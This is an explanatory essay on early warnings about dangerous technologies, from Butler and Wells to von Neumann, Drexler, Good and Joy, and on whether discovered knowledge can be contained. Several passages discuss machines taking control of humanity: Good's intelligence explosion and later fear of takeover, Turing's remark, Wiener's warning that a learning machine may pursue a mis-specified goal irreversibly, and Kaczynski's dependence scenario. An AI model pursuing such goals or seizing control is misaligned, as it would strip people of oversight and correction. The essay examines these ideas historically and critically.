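# Early warnings about dangerous technologies, and whether discovered knowledge can be contained

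## What made these technologies seem different

Some warnings about dangerous inventions stand out for a recurring fear of self-replication, in which a machine, an organism or a program makes working copies of itself, so that its numbers can grow by doubling. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler imagined machines evolving until they ruled over people. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described self-copying robots smaller than a living cell. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, urged his colleagues to give up some lines of research. He also feared that know-how alone might soon be enough to cause mass harm, with no rare material that a government could lock up. If he was right, preventing such harm depends heavily on whether anyone can contain knowledge after its discovery.

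### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann found a way around a plausible argument that machines, unlike living things, can't reproduce. The argument was that a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the other plus rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the one before. Machine tools fit this pattern, since they are more complicated than the parts they make.

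He imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in only a dozen or so kinds, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld and cut. The machine has three units.

- A is a constructor. Give it a coded description of any machine X, written φ(X), and it builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- B is a copier. Give it any description and it turns out two copies.
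- C is a controller. It switches A and B on in the right order, ties their products together and cuts the result loose.

None of the three can reproduce itself. But now attach to the combination a description of itself, φ(A + B + C), and let it run:

1. C starts B, which makes two descriptions out of one.
2. C starts A, which uses up one description and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and releases the pair.

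The offspring, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), is exactly what the process began with, but the parent no longer has its description and cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that making one more copy of the description at step 1 fixes this. With the extra copy, the number of machines that can reproduce doubles each generation instead of staying at one.

Von Neumann's self-replicating machine avoids an infinite regress because its description leaves itself out. A machine that carried a complete description of itself would also have to carry a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates it for the offspring without interpreting it. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) say the key to escaping the paradox is using the description twice, once as instructions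 and once as plain data. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they both read and duplicate. The biologist Sydney Brenner, in an interview for Web of Stories, included von Neumann's scheme in the history of DNA, although von Neumann lectured on it more than three years before anyone knew the molecule's structure.

Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, D, which can be any device. A machine with the description φ(A + B + C + D) produces offspring that also carry D. A random error in the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually makes the next generation sterile, but an error in the part that covers D produces offspring with a slightly different device, D′, and they pass the difference on. He distinguished real self-reproduction from the growth of a crystal by this capacity for heritable change. He also conjectured that machines below some level of complexity can only build things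 simpler than themselves, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts.

It is unclear how much of this applies to actual hardware, because von Neumann's first design ignored energy and assumed the parts were available. It was a logical argument, with the engineering still to do. But his machine could also do more than a replicator needs to. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that the computer scientist Christopher Langton later showed that a thing can copy itself without being able to build anything described to it.

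### Doubling every thousand seconds

In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimates how many atoms a self-copying machine would need and how quickly it could copy itself. His replicator has a robot arm that sets atoms in place, a tape of instructions, a tape reader and a simple computer. He counts fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumes a billion to leave room for error. If the arm places a million atoms a second, a full copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A bacterium takes about as long to copy itself under good conditions.

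A machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies at that rate, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

If the atoms are carbon, the 69 billion machines together weigh about a milligram and a half after ten hours, and someone glancing at the bottle might well see nothing wrong. About eight hours later they weigh a tonne (Drexler has them reaching a ton in less than a day). If they keep multiplying, they outweigh the Earth about 38 hours after the start.

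That last figure is absurd because the arithmetic leaves out physical and biological limits. Replicators need materials. Freitas and Merkle's first condition for continuous exponential growth is an abundance of them, and Drexler's machines float in a bottle of suitable chemicals. Replicators also need energy to place a billion atoms per copy, and a dense swarm has to shed the heat this work gives off. They would face predators and competitors too. Bacteria have long been able to double about this fast, but they haven't buried the planet because they run out of food and other organisms eat them.

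The copying time is an assumption too. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, a design study on the website of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler started, puts it at about 28 hours for a simple system. At that rate sixty generations take 69 days, compared with less than 17 hours at Drexler's rate. Growth is still exponential, but 69 days leaves people time to notice and respond. So the example is good evidence that growth by doubling could outrun a response if the conditions held. The calculation doesn't show whether they would hold anywhere outside the bottle, which is a question for physics and ecology.

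### Know-how without uranium

The usual comparison is with the atomic bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Even a physicist who understands a bomb perfectly cannot make one at home. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group or other private group had ever had one. He partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation, but those efforts had physical materials to control.

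Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, feared that genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom or molecule by molecule) and robotics could not be controlled by restricting access to rare materials or large facilities. He grouped the three fields as GNR and coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for mass harm that requires know-how but no such materials or facilities. The difference is one of degree, since making a bomb also takes knowledge and a biologist still needs a laboratory. A technology is knowledge-enabled to the extent that knowledge is the only scarce input.

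Self-replication and easily acquired know-how are separate properties, but each makes the other more dangerous. Destroying ten cities with nuclear bombs requires making enough material for at least ten bombs. Someone who can make a working replicator needs to make only one, because it produces its own copies without a factory. Small groups and individuals are therefore a much greater concern in these warnings than in the nuclear ones.

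Joy's remark that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and cost nothing to copy is true of explicit knowledge, but much less clearly true of tacit knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definitions of these terms from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send, such as a formula, a drawing or a computer file. Her example is the bomb blueprints that Soviet spies stole during the Second World War. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody could, so a learner has to get it through practice or from a person who already has it.

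A technology is dual use when it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Joy thought dual use was a harder problem for GNR than for nuclear technology because the same commercial laboratories would do both the useful and the dangerous work. He considered the civil and military sides of nuclear technology reasonably separable.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread of true information that can do harm directly or help someone do harm. He separates hazardous data, such as a detailed weapon design, from hazardous ideas, which give a competent developer enough to work from even in general form. The fact that something works can be hazardous in this way. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible, even without seeing a design.

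### Four meanings of containment

To contain knowledge is to keep it, or the capability it gives, from spreading to people who would misuse it. That can mean at least four things:

- stopping a discovery from being made
- keeping it secret once somebody has made it
- withholding the materials or the skill that a user would need
- policing what people do with it

A thought experiment in Bostrom's 2019 paper covers all of them. Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this. Bostrom asks what Szilard, or a government that listened to him, could do.

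The government cannot undo Szilard's discovery, but it could try to prevent others from repeating it by banning nuclear physics outside a few guarded sites. It would have to close university departments without explaining why, because the explanation would reveal the secret. The dismissed physicists would have time to guess the reason, and scientists in other countries would continue their research.

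Dangerous ideas are hard to keep secret. Szilard can ask his colleagues not to publish, but few will listen if he gives no reason, and giving the reason spreads the idea. Disgruntled employees and spies also leak secrets. Even if no one leaks the idea, it stays secret only until someone else thinks of it.

The remaining option is to control the materials. This is workable for real bombs but not in Bostrom's story, because glass and metal are everywhere. Lack of skill would not stop people either, since Bostrom stipulates that the bomb is easy to make. The authorities resort to policing, with paid informants, raids on homes, constant surveillance and harsh penalties for possession, and Bostrom counts this among the optimistic outcomes.

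The story is hypothetical, and its force comes from assuming that there are no barriers of material or skill. It gives no reason to think that any actual technology is like this. Bostrom leaves open whether civilisation will ever produce an invention that devastates it by default, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it won't.

Containment can fail in one sense and succeed in another. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and Bostrom estimates that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Secrecy therefore delayed it very little. Yet seventy years later, only nine states had nuclear weapons. The claims that knowledge always gets out and that nuclear weapons have spread slowly can both be true, and much of the argument over Joy's essay is between people who are making these different claims.

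### Four answers

The replies to the warnings fall into four groups. Joy's answer was relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology, or not to seek the knowledge that leads to it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, wanted research to continue and defences to develop alongside it, with researchers giving up only specific dangerous designs. A third group argued that social limits such as laws, markets, institutions and public resistance shape a technology long before it can do what the forecasts say. A fourth favoured international control, modelled on the American proposal of 1946 to hand dangerous atomic work to an international agency.

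Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom of inquiry is worth, but much of it is about facts. How long does a discovery stay secret when able people elsewhere are working on the same problem? How much can someone without the skill do with a written description? Has anyone managed to stop a line of research that others wanted to pursue? If nobody stops it, can defenders keep up with attackers? For AI, another question is whether a trained model spreads as easily as a formula, since anyone who has the file can copy it, or whether governments can control it through the computers needed to run it.

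## Warnings from Samuel Butler to Eric Drexler

Earlier writers had raised most of the fears Joy described in 2000. Butler had worried about machines surpassing humans, H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in a novel before the First World War, and in 1923 the Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a man-made microbe escaping into the Atlantic. These writers seldom agreed about what to do, and several thought that nobody could stop the research.

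### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius. In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has followed the animals as the animals followed the plants.

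Butler's evidence was how quickly machines had developed. He traced all machinery back to the lever and contrasted its development into the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* with the slow progress of animals and plants. People kept and improved whatever served them, so usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things in the wild. Machines were also gaining the power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for them what intellect is for us.

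Butler predicted that machines would keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, rather than massacre them, and that humans might well be more comfortable than before. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to fuel them, mend them and build their offspring. He first said that the breeding of machines would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own, since their owners had every reason to want it. He added that machines already helped to make other machines.

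Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took that as proof that people were already slaves. This is a debater's trick, since he counts both agreement and disagreement in his favour, but he has a serious point. A society can become too dependent on a technology to give it up, possibly well before the technology is dangerous.

Butler rewrote the letter several times and finally built it into a novel about an imaginary country that has outlawed machinery. Some five hundred years before the narrator arrives, a learned book convinced the inhabitants that machines would supplant them. The civil war that followed killed half the population. The winners destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agreed on after years of wrangling over a type of mangle that washerwomen used. They also burned the treatises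 on mechanics and the engineers' workshops.

Even in the story, the ban does not fully contain the knowledge. During the war, the enemies of machinery use every known improvement in weapons and invent some new ones. Centuries later, antiquarians collect the surviving fragments and work out what the machines were for. By then they have recovered most of the knowledge, and the ban holds because nobody wants to use what they have learned.

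It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. In 1865 he argued nearly the opposite in *The Press*, describing tools and machines as extra limbs that had made people what they are. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he meant to laugh at Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. People who cite him as a prophet rarely mention this. But he kept returning to the subject for nine years, which suggests he was not merely joking.

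Butler was also less alone in imagining self-reproducing machines than his reputation suggests. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical study of ideas about such machines, quotes a passage from Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby* about the awe of seeing "machines making machines" in Manchester. In 1860 the botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking readers to imagine boats that could breed. Around 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall told a Cambridge discussion club about a learning machine that might make others like itself, with slight variations that natural selection could act on. Few people heard Marshall's paper, and it wasn't published until 1994, so it can have had very little influence on the later warnings.

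It is less clear whether George Eliot borrowed from Butler. In 1879 she published a chapter in which machines learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves until they displace a feeble humanity. Butler thought she had taken it from *Erewhon*. But she had read Darwin within days of publication and moved among people who argued about whether animals were machines, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* concludes that she could easily have come up with the idea on her own. Butler had faced the same suspicion himself. Reviewers attributed the success of *Erewhon* to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, and Butler replied that he had nearly finished his book before he saw even an advertisement for Bulwer-Lytton's.

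### Soddy, Wells and the energy in the atom

The origins of the idea of an atomic weapon are better documented. The chemist Frederick Soddy had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, where they showed that radioactive elements release energy as they turn into other elements. In 1904 Soddy told British military engineers that all heavy matter probably held a store of energy like radium's. He said that anyone who learned to release it at will would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth.

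Soddy did not expect this to happen. The Earth's survival showed that nothing had ever set the process off, and he took that as the best possible assurance that nothing would. This argument is weak, because a laboratory can produce conditions that have never occurred naturally on Earth, and he later dropped it. During the First World War he asked an audience to imagine the fighting with such an explosive in use, and said that scientists were fairly certain to discover one sooner or later.

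In between, Soddy had written a mostly hopeful popular book, *The Interpretation of Radium*. Wells (1914) dedicates *The World Set Free* to that book and admits that he owes long passages to its eleventh chapter. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), a notice of the novel from that May, also traces the bomb to Soddy.

The debt is clearest in a lecture by Wells's fictional Edinburgh professor, Rufus. He holds up a bottle containing about fourteen ounces of uranium, which costs £1, and tells the crowd that it contains at least as much energy as 160 tons of burning coal. (The figure is the right order of magnitude for uranium that decays all the way to lead.) But the uranium releases its energy over ages, and no one can speed it up. Rufus says that if someone could, deserts would bloom and the poles would thaw, but he doesn't mention bombs.

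The fear was based on a real measurement. Physicists knew that the energy was there, but nobody knew how to release it quickly. Wells imagined a scientist named Holsten finding a way in 1933.

Holsten is frightened at first. He wonders whether he should publish at all, or whether some secret association of wise men should keep his work until the world is ready for it. He talks himself out of this the same evening. If he burned his papers, he writes in his diary, some other man would make the discovery within twenty years. Almost everyone who has since argued about suppressing a discovery has had to deal with this reasoning. They have also had to consider whether a twenty-year delay would be worthwhile, which Holsten does not ask.

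In the novel, atomic engines arrive first, in the 1950s, ruining the coal and oil industries and throwing millions out of work. War follows in 1956. Airmen drop atomic bombs by hand on Paris and Berlin, and others break the Dutch sea dykes. Wells's bomb works by speeding up radioactive decay, so it keeps burning instead of going off all at once as a real one does, and by the spring of 1959 nearly two hundred of these fires are alight around the world. Wells also thought about small groups. His narrator explains that the power to destroy had grown for centuries while the power to escape had not, until a man could carry enough in a handbag to wreck half a city. This is close to Joy's fear of what individuals might do, although Wells's bombers still need a rare manufactured substance he calls Carolinum.

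Wells wanted an end to separate sovereign states. In his story, the surviving rulers meet above Lake Maggiore and agree to form a single world government, which then has to deal with a Balkan king who has kept some bombs. In a 1921 preface, Wells called the case against separate states the part of the book that still mattered, and admitted that the story had got far more wrong than right. He had supposed that a catastrophe would bring leaders to their senses. After the First World War he found only a League of Nations without the United States or Russia, and he concluded that the disaster had been either too small or too slow to change anyone's mind.

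Ornaverum's *world set free*, a web page about Wells's novel, says that Szilard read the book in 1932, the year before he thought of the chain reaction. Szilard recalled that it impressed him greatly, but that he took it for fiction and didn't start wondering whether such things could happen. When he later thought of the chain reaction, he knew from Wells what it might lead to, and for that reason he tried to keep his patent secret.

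The evidence for a second supposed debt to Wells looks weaker. In a 1924 article, Winston Churchill asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a whole block of buildings. Ornaverum reports that Graham Farmelo, who wrote *Churchill's Bomb*, thinks the image comes straight from Wells. But the bombs in the novel are black spheres two feet across, and the bomb-thrower needs both hands to lift one. Churchill could have taken the general idea from Wells, but not the comparison to an orange.

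Wells was proud of his forecast and exaggerated how early he had made it. The University of Illinois Library's *The World Set Free* displays a letter of October 1945 in which he says that he explained the inevitability of the atomic bomb "half a century ago", although he had done so only thirty-one years before the letter.

### Haldane's hopes and Russell's reply

J. B. S. Haldane, the Cambridge biochemist, thought Wells too cautious. In February 1923 he read a paper to a student society and soon published it as *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*. He teased Wells for suggesting in 1902 that aeroplanes might be useful in war by 1950. Wells conceded the point in his own preface, calling himself a slow prophet. Haldane expected the next great changes to come from biology. He presented his predictions as an essay by an imaginary student of the future, when most children grow in artificial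 wombs and hardly anyone finds this odd.

The same student describes an alga that a scientist makes in 1940 to take nitrogen from the air and feed it to crops. Two years later one strain gets into the sea and multiplies so fast that the surface of the tropical Atlantic turns to jelly for two months and wrecks the weather in Europe. Then some of the plankton evolve to digest it, fish thrive on the plankton, and the world has more food than it can sell. Haldane described a runaway replicator more than sixty years before Drexler did, along with the standard objection that other organisms would eat it. He told the story to amuse and gave no reason to think that the plankton would always adapt in time.

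Haldane asked whether people could stop scientific research. He thought it was still young enough for a sufficiently universal protest to end it, but he saw no prospect of one. Capitalists would protect scientists, who made them money, and governments would hardly give up the advantages that research brought them over their rivals. He was fairly cheerful about this because he thought applied science makes old injustices worse until ordinary people can't bear them and put an end to them. For example, he expected that nobody would be safely behind the front line in the next war, and that everybody would then understand what war was.

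Bertrand Russell answered Haldane in 1924 with *Icarus, or the Future of Science*, named after Daedalus's son, who died after his father taught him to fly. Russell opens with Haldane's book and says that long experience of statesmen and governments has made him sceptical. He argues that science gives people more power to do what they already want but has not made them kinder or more self-controlled, and that those who already run large organisations are best placed to use it. He therefore expected science to strengthen whoever was in charge, through larger industries, more destructive wars and better propaganda. He also thought governments might one day use hormones to make children docile, or decide for political reasons who should have offspring.

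Russell toyed with a technical cure in which a secret society of physiologists might kidnap the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with something that made them benevolent. But he saw that the physiologists would need the injection first, or they would keep the power for themselves. Holsten's secret association of wise men has the same defect. Russell's only solid hope was that a single power, perhaps the United States, might come to dominate the world and slowly turn its rule into an orderly world government, and he wasn't sure that this would be better than collapse.

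Haldane and Russell disagreed more about politics than about science. Haldane believed that worsening abuses would lead people to correct them, while Russell thought that the people responsible for the abuses would have the means to prevent any correction. Neither offered much evidence beyond the recent war, which they interpreted differently.

### Wiener and the uses of refusal

After Hiroshima, some of the people giving warnings had built weapons. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent part of the Second World War working out how to predict the paths of aircraft so that gunners could hit them. A researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a wartime paper to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947.

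Norbert Wiener wrote that scholars had always given information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that the atomic bomb had changed the situation. He said its makers had put enormous power into the hands of the people they trusted least to use it. He argued that guided missiles would only kill foreign civilians and would not protect American ones, and he said he would publish no further work that could do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

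Wiener told his correspondent that he was refusing as a matter of form, since anyone who tried hard enough could get the paper elsewhere. A year later, in *Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists did not even have the choice of suppressing the new science of control and communication, because the most they could do by holding back was to leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. This view is in tension with the letter, but the two can be reconciled, because one scientist's refusal can keep his own conscience clear and draw attention to a danger even if it does not reduce the danger.

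In May 1960 *Science* published Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". In it he challenged the belief, comforting to many readers, that a machine can only do what people have told it to do. He pointed to a program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel that had learned to play draughts well enough to beat Samuel. Samuel understood the rules by which it learned, but he couldn't foresee its moves.

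Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast and so irreversibly that its owners can no longer step in by the time they understand what it is doing. He argued that they must therefore be sure the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. His military example was a computer that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring of the game differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything else the country values, including its survival.

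Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that its conclusions follow from the program and data people put in. That is true, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose talisman has no will either. The harm in the story comes from a request that the man failed to think through. Wiener therefore proposed a modest remedy, which was that scientists should use their imaginations to the full and work out where a new technique might lead before they release it.

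He took up self-reproduction in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book of 1964 on cybernetics and religion. Wiener knew von Neumann well but proposed a different scheme. Von Neumann's automaton builds a new body from a description. Wiener was interested in copying what a machine does. The steps run roughly like this:

1. Take a device whose workings are unknown, and beside it an assembly of standard parts with adjustable connections.
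2. Feed the same random electrical noise into both.
3. Compare the outputs, and use the comparison to adjust the connections until the assembly responds as the device does.

The assembly is then a working copy of the device, even if the two look nothing alike. But somebody has to supply the standard parts, so such machines couldn't multiply on their own in a field or an ocean. Wiener worried about people he called gadget worshippers, not about the number of machines. Gadget worshippers would hand decisions to a machine to escape the blame for them, and he thought somebody might hand over the decision to start a nuclear war.

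### Von Neumann against a ban

Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb, and in 1955 he joined the commission that ran the American nuclear programme. In June of that year *Fortune* published his essay "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann thought the danger arose because technology was running out of room. During the industrial revolution, new machines let people do more, and they could spread the effects over more territory. By 1955 weapons and communications could reach the whole planet, so there was no more territory to spread into, and the planet was still divided into states that could each act alone. He thought nuclear weapons were only the most obvious case. He noted that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already be warming the atmosphere, and that governments might learn to alter the climate on purpose, for instance by spreading dark material on polar ice so that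 it absorbed more sunlight. A country that did this would change its neighbours' weather along with its own, and he expected the resulting quarrels to make those of 1955 look simple.

The natural response was to prohibit the dangerous techniques and keep the others. He gave four reasons why it would fail.

In "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". The same meteorology would produce methods for making rain and for ruining a harvest. He cited military secrecy, where officials had tried very hard to separate classified science from open science and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time.

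An army may want only a five-year delay from secrecy, but a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. Von Neumann guessed that any division of a field into permitted and forbidden subjects would break down within a decade.

A ban also rewards cheating if the forbidden technique has military value and is close to a permitted one, because a state that breaks the ban gains an advantage over every state that keeps it. The ban would therefore have to cover the whole world, under an authority strong enough to enforce it. But if nations could agree to create such an authority, they would already have solved the political problem that made the technology dangerous.

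His last and, he thought, most important reason was that prohibition went against the whole spirit of industrial society. Invention could hardly be separated from scientific inquiry, and he couldn't imagine people giving up either.

"For progress there is no cure," John von Neumann wrote in "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955). He thought the only safeguard left was a long series of small, correct decisions, made from year to year. He considered it unreasonable to ask for a complete plan and could name only the qualities these decisions would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

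The argument about enforcement is the strongest of the four, because even Wells needed a ruined world before the rulers at his council above Lake Maggiore would give up their sovereignty. The argument about separation is weaker. Von Neumann had good evidence that secrets leak, but he quickly concluded from it that controls on a technology fail. He did not consider how much a government might achieve by controlling a scarce material without restricting the knowledge, even though plutonium was such a material and his own commission produced it.

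### Good's last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good is included here because of one paragraph in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

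The first steps follow from the definition, but an explosion also requires each machine to improve on its predecessor by enough to keep the process going. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The total improvement will never reach 22 per cent, however many machines are built. If every gain is 10 per cent instead, ability doubles about every seven generations without limit. Good assumed something like the second case and did not argue for it. Which case holds depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find as machines get better at finding them.

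Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the end of the twentieth century. Most of the paper is about how to build one, with long passages on how a brain or a network might store meanings. He didn't write it as a warning. He mentioned the danger in one conditional clause and didn't propose a way to make a machine docile. He changed his mind in old age. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* quotes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good suspects that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition will keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

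There is at least a partial link between Butler and Good. Good worked under Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the war, and Turing, who had read Butler, said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*. It is unclear whether Good owed his idea to either of them, because neither Butler nor Turing in that talk went from a machine that can design machines to a runaway series, the step that gives Good's paragraph its force. Von Neumann came closer with his conjecture about a threshold of complexity for machines that build machines. The Illinois lectures containing that conjecture were not published until 1966, though he had published a shorter account of his theory in 1951.

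### Drexler's gray goo

Drexler made self-replication central to the argument again. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things by placing atoms according to a program. The idea was new to most of the book's readers. He expected assemblers to cure diseases and make goods almost free, but the chapter "Engines of Destruction" discusses the harm they might do.

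Drexler thought that even crude replicators might outcompete highly evolved organisms if they were made of better parts, just as early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because the transistor was a better device. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that could live on almost anything might spread on the wind like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days.

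Drexler reports that people in the field called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name is a reminder that something can outcompete other life and still be less valuable than a weed.

The comparison with computers is the weakest part of Drexler's argument. Transistors succeeded in a market where engineers built, powered and repaired them. A solar cell captures sunlight more efficiently than a leaf, but a leaf belongs to a plant that grows from a seed, finds its own water and heals when damaged. A replicator would need to do all of that with its superior parts before it could compete outdoors. Drexler gave reasons to think this was physically possible, and he could point to living cells as proof that molecular machines can copy themselves. He could not show that the kind of replicator he described would outgrow bacteria in ordinary soil.

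Gray goo fills only a small part of the chapter, but it is the part people remember. Drexler thought that careful designers could avoid such an accident, and he gave more space to the deliberate use of replicators. He wrote that devastating the Earth with bombs takes a great deal of special hardware and rare isotopes, but that a single self-copying speck of ordinary elements might be enough. Joy drew the same contrast, between uranium and know-how, in his essay fourteen years later. Drexler also feared governments. Rulers have always needed their subjects as workers and soldiers, but a state with replicators and intelligent machines might not need people at all.

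Drexler considered trying to suppress the technology and decided against it. Individual researchers could refuse to take part, as Wiener had, but others would take their places. A single country could forbid the work, but it would then have to face whatever its rivals built, with no understanding of it. A worldwide ban would be better in principle, but Drexler doubted that anyone could enforce it, because there was no single project to forbid. Chemists, biologists and computer engineers were all moving towards assemblers by separate routes, in ordinary laboratories, and each step paid for itself with a new drug or a faster chip. Inspectors can look for a reactor or listen for a bomb test, but they would find it much harder to pick out one dangerous line of work in a building full of useful ones.

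Drexler's argument adds the profit motive to von Neumann's argument about lions and lambs, and it has a similar gap. Drexler makes a good case that nobody could stop all the work leading towards assemblers. It is less clear that nobody could forbid the last step, from an assembler that works inside a factory to a replicator that can feed itself in the open. That step is a separate engineering task with few obvious customers.

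Drexler thought assemblers would come whatever anyone did, so he cared most about who would build them first and how well prepared they would be. He wanted the democracies to keep the lead, to cooperate with each other and with their rivals where they could, and to have defences he called "active shields" in place before dangerous replicators appeared. He also wanted the public to debate these issues more competently. In two later chapters, he proposed formal hearings at which experts would settle disputed technical facts, and a network of linked electronic documents in which readers could find criticisms of a claim next to it.

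## Bill Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s, and it calmed him. If nanotechnology was going to make almost everything cheap, he saw less need to stay up all night solving problems. He would explain the idea to friends and then, as homework, ask them to use nanotechnology to create a vampire, with extra credit for an antidote. He knew there were dangers and said so at a nanotechnology conference in 1989. But physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to internet software.

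Joy had changed his mind by April 2000, when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The change took about eighteen months and began in a hotel bar.

### Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec

In the autumn of 1998 Joy and Kurzweil both spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference. Afterwards Joy was in the bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument that he and Searle had started on a panel. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor and was surprised to hear him call them a near-term possibility. Even if Searle was right, robots could still be dangerous,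 since a robot doesn't have to be conscious to take the resources that people live on.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was a long quotation about what might happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. Readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it.

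Over seventeen years, Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane and felt that he could easily have been the next target. Joy took up one of Kaczynski's arguments, about dependence on machines, because calling its author a Luddite does not refute it.

The argument takes up three paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed under duress to try to stop his bombings. Kaczynski supposes that the machines exist and considers two cases. In one, people let the machines make their own decisions. He thinks people would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".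 He doesn't think people would knowingly surrender power or that machines would seize it. In the other case, a small elite keeps control of the large systems and no longer needs anybody else's labour. It might kill everyone else, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals.

Butler had made the point about dependence in 1863. Kaczynski's version is better because it explains how people could become dependent on machines without anyone making an obvious mistake. It assumes that they would keep no older, simpler systems as a backup. That might well be the case, since backups cost money and the machines would seem to be working.

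Joy wanted to give up only part of modern technology, whereas Kaczynski wanted to destroy the industrial system in every country and burn the technical books. Kaczynski accepted that many people would die as a result. He thought nobody could keep some modern technology without keeping most of it.

Kaczynski and Joy also took different views on whether knowledge can be lost. Kaczynski separated technology that a village can use unaided from technology that depends on a large organisation. After Rome fell, craftsmen went on building water wheels, but the aqueducts decayed and nobody rebuilt them. He expected refrigerators to go the same way if industry collapsed. Joy thought that ideas can't be contained once they are released. The two views are compatible, because Joy was in effect predicting that the most dangerous technologies would stop depending on large organisations.

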